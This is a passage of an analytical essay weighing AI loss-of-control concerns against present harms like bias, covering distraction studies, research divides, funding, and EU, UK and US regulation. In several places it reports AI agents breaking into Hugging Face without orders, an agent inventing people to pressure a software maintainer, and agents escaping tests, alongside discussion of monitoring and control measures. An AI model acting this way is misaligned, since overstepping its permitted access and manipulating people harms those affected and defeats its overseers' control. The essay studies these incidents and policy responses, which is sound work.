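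AISI's account supports the concern about false reassurance. The institute had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, partly because it was unclear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If specialists in dangerous AI behaviour can relax too much because earlier models behaved well, a company under commercial pressure probably can too.

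Visible manipulation can also help prevent loss of control by serving as a warning. After the incident, AISI began to tighten its controls on internet access and to introduce monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. A developer who trains away only the clumsy attempts at manipulation would lose such warnings without removing the danger.

The objection applies less to work that strengthens institutions. A court or newspaper that is good at establishing facts is useful whatever goals an AI system has, and it doesn't make the system look safer than it is. But accurate information would not prevent every kind of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI system does what it is told. A ministry that receives only honest advice from AI could still become unable to make decisions without it.

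Some kinds of work on manipulation help prevent loss of control more than others. A media literacy campaign may protect voters from fake videos, but it would do little to stop an AI agent from deceiving the engineer who checks its code. Testing whether the agent can deceive that engineer, and setting up an alarm for when it tries, would help much more directly.

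## Does concern about loss of control take attention and money from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that concern about catastrophic AI risk reduces concern about, or action on, the harms people already suffer. Because money and attention are limited, it could be true even if every technique for keeping AI under control also made chatbots more honest.

### The argument in 2023

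In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) then published a reply from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the ongoing harms, among them the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of such minds shifts responsibility from companies to machines.

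Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from that June, gave two different reasons. Fear of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The fear also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The magazine Undark argued that society can in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but money and attention are finite, so putting speculative risks first leaves less for present ones.

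These arguments need different kinds of evidence. A survey can show whether people who read about extinction worry less about bias, but not whether executives dominate the meetings where governments discuss AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that the arguments hold only if talk of existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects) causes the effect in question and that effect draws action away from present harms. Investment in AI rose along with fears of extinction, for example, but the success of ChatGPT may explain both. The paper concedes that a warning could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

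In writing about the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety, Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. His few examples from the safety side include Geoffrey Hinton's remark that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias, but Hinton added that people urgently need to confront bias. This asymmetry doesn't show that the complaints from AI ethics are unfounded, because safety researchers would have little reason to complain if they were getting most of the attention.

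### Public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the hypothesis in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

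Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The experiments took place in February 2024 (3,000 Americans), May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June (4,800 Americans). The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

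| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
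| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results about immediate harm were increases, though only the one from February was statistically clear. The seventh, from May, was a drop of 0.42 points that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment did not reproduce this drop, and a rough calculation from its margin of error suggests that any drop was no larger than about 0.2 points. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so British readers may have reacted differently.

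Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. So reading five headlines about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), which Häggström cites, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing problems in AI ethics.

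The experiments cannot show how years of such headlines would affect readers. They also leave out competition for space. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about a biased welfare algorithm, but the experiments' control group read nothing. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's title.

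People who set agendas may also behave differently from survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do the work, but bias still got less time at the summit.

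Hoes and Gilardi also did not report whether reading about bias makes people worry less about catastrophe. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that calls the experiments "rather definitive". The post itself claims that in American politics, AI ethics has damaged AI safety rather than the reverse, because officials who dislike AI ethics now distrust the word "safety" too. It offers no measurements to support this.

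The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, who publicly admitted that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had not borne out the second worry either. He thought the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since 2023, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is informative because he had held the opposite view, but it is one expert's reading of politics.

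*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. One might expect warnings about extinction to do better than this if they crowded out everything else. The method only ranks messages against each other, so people may still have found the weakest ones worrying. The messages covered six themes, none of which was bias or misinformation. Inequality came closest, and it also did poorly.

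Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they hope this will create public demand for measures against all the risks of AI, including catastrophe. People who fear extinction would then be publicising harms that voters already recognise, which is close to the reverse of distraction. But such a campaign would focus on the harms that concern voters most, and might help someone wrongly accused of welfare fraud no more than a campaign about extinction would.

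AI as a whole also gets little public attention. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or the advance of technology as the country's most important problem, although many say they are worried about it when asked directly. In Häggström's terms, the pool of attention for AI still has plenty of room to grow, so a surge of interest in AI takeover could draw attention from war or the cost of living instead of from bias.

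### Researchers who rarely meet

Concern about loss of control could also draw researchers away from present harms, if talented people who would have studied discrimination study deception instead. The available studies don't measure this directly, but they do show how closely the two fields are connected.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. For ethics they took everything from two specialist conferences since 2018. For safety, which has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they combined an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it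 brings the concerns of both fields together. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low. Leaving out 19 papers without an available full text, the result was:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Most of the 95.4% of papers counted as disengaged may simply be about something else, so the figure isn't necessarily a sign of mutual contempt. A paper about face recognition working badly for people with dark skin, for example, doesn't need to discuss AI takeover. The count also includes papers that mention the other field in passing. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers referred to the other field at least once.

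The classifier adds some uncertainty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked its scores by annotating 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the classifier, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the classifier's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check. Only 100 of the annotated papers came from the disengaged group, so the check could easily have missed a few errors there. If 2% of the papers in that group were misclassified, the other three modes would gain about 67 papers, on top of the 163 they have now. Disengagement would still be by far the most common mode.

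Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers were openly hostile. Some of the hostile papers argue for the distraction hypothesis, claiming that talk of future threats hides harms that AI systems already cause.

The fields overlap most often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. About a third of the papers that engaged closely with the other field dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share dealt with learning a reward from human judgements. Only about a tenth of disengaged papers dealt with each topic. In papers that try to connect the fields, researchers often apply a safety method to an ethical question, for example by using a reward model to represent several groups' values. In confrontational papers, researchers doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. Preference training also had its clearest effects on present harms, both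 good and bad, in this area.

Papers that connect the two fields almost never deal with robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. About 20% of the papers that didn't engage with the other field dealt with it, but none of the 91 that engaged closely did. This may be a missed opportunity, because robust models are also harder for users to misuse.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

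The same data also suggest that the two fields are less divided. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used keywords from both fields. A single mixed paper is enough to put an author in this group, but the figure still means that many researchers are not pure specialists. Technical work in the two fields can also be much the same, as with interpretability and transparency.

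Neither study shows that safety research takes people away from ethics. Roytburg and Miller's sample contained about as many papers purely on ethics (2,959) as purely on safety (2,874), but nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety research hadn't grown. The separation between the fields makes it less likely that established researchers switch in large numbers, since someone trained in critical theory can't easily start editing a model's activations. Competition for new students is more plausible, because a computer science student interested in the social effects of AI could choose either field.

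### Money

Häggström cites an early comparison of AI ethics before and after spring 2023, when warnings about extinction first received wide coverage. It suggested a substantial net increase in attention and resources for ethics over the rest of the year, although he stresses that other causes could explain it. The most obvious is ChatGPT, which had made people more interested in AI in general.

The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of work on present harms. The table shows their grants to three organisations in 2021 and in 2023, up to November.

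| Recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford: $0.57 million over five years | Ford: $1.33 million over three years; MacArthur: $0.50 million over two years |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Ford: $1.00 million over three years; MacArthur: $1.00 million over two years | Ford: $1.10 million over two years |
| AI for the People | Ford: $0.30 million; MacArthur: $0.20 million over two years | MacArthur: $0.35 million over two years |
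| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

The total barely grew, and after inflation it probably shrank slightly, but several of the 2023 grants were for shorter periods, so they provided more money per year. The foundations had evidently not abandoned present harms. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on current harms, but gave no timetable. Still, foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so 2023 was too early to see the full effect of that spring's warnings. Three organisations are also a small sample, and they include some of the best-known critics of the industry.

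Whether AI safety funding takes money from work on present harms depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded. Roytburg and Miller describe AI safety as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. If they could not fund AI safety, donors with that priority would probably fund work on pandemics or nuclear war before work on biased hiring software. The Ford Foundation would also be unlikely to stop funding the Algorithmic Justice League because someone else had given money to a laboratory that studies deceptive models.

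Companies and governments are more likely to make direct trade-offs. If a firm has a fixed budget for responsible AI, each person it hires to monitor its agents is one fewer to test its products for bias. A national research council with a fixed fund for AI faces the same choice. To use invented numbers, suppose safety receives $100 million from private donors and $100 million from such fixed budgets. If 5% of the private money and half of the fixed-budget money would otherwise have gone to present harms, work on those harms loses $55 million, $50 million of it from the fixed budgets. Public alarm about AI would have to bring that work $55 million of new money to make up the loss. A test of the distraction hypothesis should therefore examine company and government budgets before philanthropic grants.

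### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wide coverage of his resignation revived the dispute. Critics have since made at least three different claims about such warnings: that they are insincere, that they are mistaken, and that they crowd out other concerns.

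Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to cynics who think AI companies are insincere about the danger and raise it for motives such as making their products seem powerful, distracting people from near-term harms or persuading governments to ban smaller competitors. He replies that many people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed and while he was working outside the technology industry.

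This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. Sincere warnings can still be wrong, because academics and executives may share the same mistake, and they can still take attention and money from present harms.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball says that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He complains that journalists seldom asked where claims like Coxon's came from and assumed that people who build the technology must know best. He also thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth, so showing that they are sincere would not answer his argument. His complaint resembles Nature's worry in 2023 about who gets to speak. Alexander's evidence hardly addresses it. The survey of academics answers it only in part, since Ball could reply that the industry has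 influenced them too.

Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but consider them wrong and counterproductive. They agree that governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks, but object that predictions of extinction attract the coverage these better-supported dangers deserve. For example, the summer's break-ins by AI agents received far fewer headlines than Coxon's resignation. The timing weakens this evidence of crowding out. The break-ins became public in July and Coxon resigned in September, so his resignation can't have caused the thin coverage in July and August. A simpler explanation is that hacks are in the news every day and these did ordinary readers no obvious harm.

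Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes the crowding-out claim most directly. In *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), an interview with Axios, he says that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but that it is "stealing all the attention". He fears that if the public panics about extinction, nobody will be able to discuss anything else, such as how to encourage firms to use AI to support workers instead of replacing them. He may be right about the weeks after Coxon's resignation, though the interview contains no measurements. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues a year earlier, jobs moved Americans more than any other theme. It would support his claim if the same test now showed that extinction moved them more than jobs.

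Häggström thinks the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. In a chapter drafted in 2024 and published in 2026, he argues that the two fields should join forces against accelerationists, people who want to develop AI as fast as possible. He also argues that the dispute about distraction depends partly on whether existential risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, money spent on it is wasted even if AI ethics loses nothing. If it is real, some loss to other causes might be worth accepting. Häggström believes the risk is real and says critics rarely explain where the arguments for it fail.

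It is useful to measure crowding out separately from the chance of extinction, because people who disagree about that chance can still agree on whether a newspaper has cut its coverage of bias. A safety researcher who cares about bias would also want to know whether it has.

### Present harm and failures of control after the 2026 incidents

Critics now have a harder time contrasting real harms with imaginary ones than they did in 2023, because agents have since broken into Hugging Face without orders, and another agent has invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. In the second case, a system acting outside its instructions attempted manipulation, which is a present harm. Money spent on preventing such incidents therefore helps address both present harms and loss of control.

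But extinction is still a forecast. The incidents show that agents can act against their operators' wishes, but not that agents could permanently prevent people from regaining control. Someone can therefore want better monitoring of agents now and still think Coxon's prediction is baseless. The incidents also don't refute DAIR's point about responsibility. A headline about an AI that "escaped" can distract from the company that chose the test, built the environment and decided how closely to monitor it.

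The incidents may even increase competition for resources. While failures of control were hypothetical, people working on bias could argue that their problem deserved priority because it already had victims. Now both are present harms, and a regulator with ten inspectors must choose between investigating an agent that attacked a company last summer and a hiring program that may be rejecting qualified women today.

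## Do laws and public bodies serve both aims, or trade one for the other?

The basic case for shared laws is that, whichever harm people fear, the same companies decide what to build, how carefully to test it and when to release it, and they usually know most about what went wrong. A regulator with few inspectors has to choose which cases to pursue, but it doesn't need different powers for each. If it can demand a company's test results, it can check them for bias in a hiring model or for signs that an agent might escape from a test.

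Outside audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, documentation and liability all bind a company without anyone having to settle which harm is worse. But a measure can cover both groups of problems and still suit one better. Liability, for example, works best for harms that somebody notices and that a company can afford. A firm hacked by an AI agent can add up its losses and sue, but a woman rejected by a hiring model may not know that a model ranked her CV, let alone how it ranked other people's. And no court could make a developer pay for a catastrophe that had bankrupted it.

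### What the EU requires of the most advanced models

The European Union's AI Act covers both hiring software and the most powerful models, and its rules take effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

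A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

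These companies must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the UN panel's broad definition. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Those people could arguably include an engineer who decides whether to release a powerful model.

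Bias is not one of the four risks. The Code mentions non-discrimination, false content and concentration of power only as examples for companies to draw on when they look for further risks. It also lists discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce misinformation among the model traits that might lead to a systemic risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Hiring bias will often fail the first condition, because small and old models have it too. A developer could therefore follow the Code conscientiously without ever testing whether its model ranks CVs fairly.

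### How far the shared measures reach

The Code's procedures are broader than its list of four risks. Companies must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the company's model was involved | Days after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
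| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 |

For each incident, the company must describe the victims, the chain of events and the causes, and keep the records for at least five years. But the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company learns that its model was involved. Break-ins tend to trigger security alerts. Bias is harder to notice, since the hiring experiments needed hundreds of paired applications to reveal it, and a developer seldom sees the decisions its customers make. So this duty will probably produce many more reports of hacking than of discrimination, even if discrimination is more common.

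Outside evaluation has a similar gap. Companies must normally let independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, but they may skip this if the model is no riskier than an earlier one or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators should also get access, where appropriate, to a model's internal activity and to a version with few safeguards. Researchers on hidden bias would want the same conditions, but a company that has not identified bias as a systemic risk has no duty under the Code to invite them in.

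Whistleblower protection is broader in scope but weaker in form. The Code lists not retaliating against staff as one example of a healthy attitude to risk, not as a separate commitment. In an accompanying statement, its lead drafters said existing legal protection was inadequate and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office has since opened one, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with AI developers can use it to report any suspected violation of the Act, whether it involves an agent that evades its monitors or a system that exploits vulnerable users.

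Under the documentation rules, information goes mostly to the regulator. Companies give the AI Office a full report on each model, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but they publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A journalist checking a claim about manipulation would therefore have much less information than an official.

### Which rules apply after the 2026 changes

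The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before many of its rules had taken effect. The table combines the European Commission's account of enforcement with the dates in its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Harm | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and large-scale manipulation | Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
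| Systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways | Ban | February 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deception about whether something is AI | Chatbots must identify themselves, and deepfakes must carry a label | August 2026 |
| Sexual deepfakes made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Ban on systems that generate them | December 2026 |
| Bias in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | Rules for high-risk systems | December 2027 |
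| Faults in AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Rules for high-risk systems | August 2028 |

Without the amendment, the rules on hiring and credit would have applied from August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the risk of losing control of its model, but until December 2027 nobody can enforce the Act's high-risk rules against the seller of a biased hiring program. Older laws against discrimination still apply, but they do not require the seller to check for bias in advance.

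The delay appears to result from slow preparation rather than from a decision to put loss of control ahead of bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and national governments' slowness in setting up their supervisory bodies. The delay also covers rules for AI in critical infrastructure, which someone worried about loss of control would hardly want to postpone. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself, while national authorities supervise most other systems. Protection against bias therefore suffers first when the national authorities fall behind.

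Still, lawmakers moved quickly on another present harm. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after sexual images made with Grok appeared there. Six months later the amendment banned systems that make such images. The victims are identifiable, and voters can easily see the harm. People whom a scoring program has wrongly rejected seldom know it, so they put less pressure on lawmakers.

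The new ban is also one of the clearest examples of control and a content rule as complements in the economic sense, where each makes the other more valuable. It covers systems built to make the forbidden images, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation suggests refusal training, output filters and monitoring for abuse, and the standard for precautions is the state of the art. Without workable safeguards, the second part of the ban would force honest providers to either break the law or withdraw their image generators. As safeguards improve, the law can require more of every provider, including those that would not have bothered on their own. The ban gives even a provider that wants the harm a reason to use control to prevent it.

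The amendment helps with bias in one respect. Checking whether a program treats ethnic groups equally often requires data on people's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to firms that use high-risk systems and to those that provide or use other AI. It was also meant to take effect before the high-risk rules so that companies could prepare, but the permission is useful only to companies that want to look for bias.

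### The UK institute that set bias aside

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it assigned the institute to work on both groups of problems. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare that month's AI Safety Summit, told a House of Commons committee that he regarded unacceptable bias as a safety risk.

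In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work on criminal misuse.

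The government denied that much had changed. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) added in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, that deciding what counts as bias had never been central to its work. That may describe the staff's actual work, but it does not fit the promise of 2023. If the institute had done little on bias, the new name did little practical harm to that work, but it did remove the expectation that a well-funded team with early access to new models would work on bias.

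Kyle said that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy). Specialists in biological weapons are probably not the best people to audit hiring software, but Kyle's statement included no figures for the staff or money given to the bias work.

Critics saw a turn towards the security services. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes concerns from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) describes the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military and security uses of AI.

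Loss of control does not seem to have displaced bias here. The press release that dropped bias doesn't mention losing control of AI. It stresses national security and economic growth, and announces an agreement with Anthropic. Kyle brought up loss of control in his later statement, and again in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, which said that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Kyle, 2025). The government had also changed since the founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), which was published under Rishi Sunak's Conservative administration. The Conservatives lost power in July 2024. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language resembled what American leaders were saying that week about not being too averse to risk.

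The new remit also mixes present and future harms. The institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which have victims today, and dropped the subjects on which people disagree politically about what counts as harm. Almost nobody defends fraud, but a minister can expect political opposition for letting a public body decide what counts as bias or acceptable speech.

### Federal and state measures in the United States

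The American government made a similar change more openly. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July its AI Action Plan called for the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also recommended research on interpretability and control, and tests of advanced models for national security risks. An executive order issued the same day as the plan required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The administration was still interested in bias, but it now mainly used the word to mean political slant rather than unequal treatment of job applicants.

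The administration would very likely have cut the references to diversity and misinformation even if nobody had ever worried about losing control of AI, because its opposition to diversity programmes, and to misinformation work it regarded as censorship, extended far beyond AI. It also removed "Safety" from the institute's name, which would be odd if the safety community had been behind the cuts. The Action Plan alone is therefore weak evidence that fairness was traded for control.

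Some states passed separate laws for different AI harms. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. To count as a catastrophe under the bill, a single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage, so long-running discrimination by a hiring model could fall outside the definition.

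Two weeks later Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human if a reasonable user could be misled, and requires their operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Between the two signings, state rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect. California did all three within a few weeks, which suggests that attention to catastrophe did not use up its legislature's capacity for other AI problems. But California is a large state with specialised regulators, and a smaller one might have had to choose.

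A law on bias can stall for other reasons, as Colorado's did. The state passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it in August 2025, before it took effect, after technology companies and other businesses objected to the cost and difficulty of complying. As with the EU's high-risk rules, the obstacle was the burden on the many firms that sell or use such systems. A law on catastrophic risk binds only a handful of rich developers, so it is cheaper to enforce and has fewer opponents.

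### Open models, licences and computing power

Some proposed laws would reduce one kind of harm and probably increase the other. A government could ban developers from publishing the parameters of powerful models, require a licence to train them, or monitor who uses large amounts of computing power. These measures keep dangerous models away from careless and malicious people, but also leave more power with whoever still has access.

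Licensing that limits how many organisations have powerful models can make serious accidents much rarer, but it can also make large-scale manipulation much more likely and leave users with fewer alternatives. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the organisations act independently. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident a year is 63% with 100 organisations. If licences cut the number to 5, it falls to about 5%. If each organisation also has an equal share of the public as users and a 10% chance of deciding to manipulate them, the expected share of people manipulated is 10% in both cases. But the chance that at least a fifth of the public is manipulated at the same time is only about 0.2% with 100 organisations, compared with 41% with 5.

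Restricting open models would also stop much of the research on present harms. Without access to the models' parameters, Karvonen and Marks could not have edited hiring decisions, and Sun and colleagues could not have traced hidden bias inside a model. The EU's Code gives evaluators access that could replace some of this, but a company chooses its own evaluators and they look for systemic risks. Defenders of restriction can argue that nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. Outside researchers could work on older or smaller open models, but they might miss faults that appear only in the newest ones.

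Lawmakers can regulate open models without banning them. Under the EU's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open-source. This may be fair to developers, who cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, but it gives weaker protection to the victims of those copies.

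Regulators who monitor computing power have to choose a threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The Code's lead drafters warn that it may cover hundreds within a few years, most of them no longer among the most advanced, and they want the Commission to raise or replace it. A fixed threshold would gradually subject smaller competitors to rules meant for the largest firms. Raising it would limit that burden but would exempt dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power.

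In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience instead of restriction. Restriction tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, whereas resilience means making society better able to withstand them. For example, a fraudster might ask a model for a persuasive email. The model often can't distinguish his request from a salesman's, so limiting access to models would inconvenience many honest people. Better email filters and a bank that checks unusual payments would protect the victim whichever model the fraudster used, or if he wrote the email himself. Resilience also doesn't depend on every government and company preventing leaks. If a restricted model leaked, a society that relied on the restriction would have no other defence.

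Much of what makes society resilient to catastrophe would also reduce present harms. For example, a software project that checks contributions carefully is safer from both human criminals and AI agents.

People who favour restriction reply that resilience usually comes from experience. Banks improved their defences over decades of fraud, but a society might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic or an irreversible loss of control. Defences also take time to build, and slowing the spread of dangerous models can provide that time. The summer's break-ins partly support both sides. People discovered and stopped the agents, as an advocate of resilience would expect, but by then the break-in at Hugging Face had gone on for days. Faster or more careful agents would have left people less time to respond.

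The answer depends partly on the harm. Restriction makes most sense where a single misuse could do enormous, permanent damage and few people have a legitimate need for the capability, as with designing a deadly virus. It makes little sense for political persuasion, because persuasion is part of ordinary democratic life and Hackenburg and colleagues could improve it with a model small enough to run on a laptop. The case for restriction is less clear for loss of control. Licences could keep the most capable agents away from careless firms, but the agents that broke out in July belonged to OpenAI, which would surely have had a licence.

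### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

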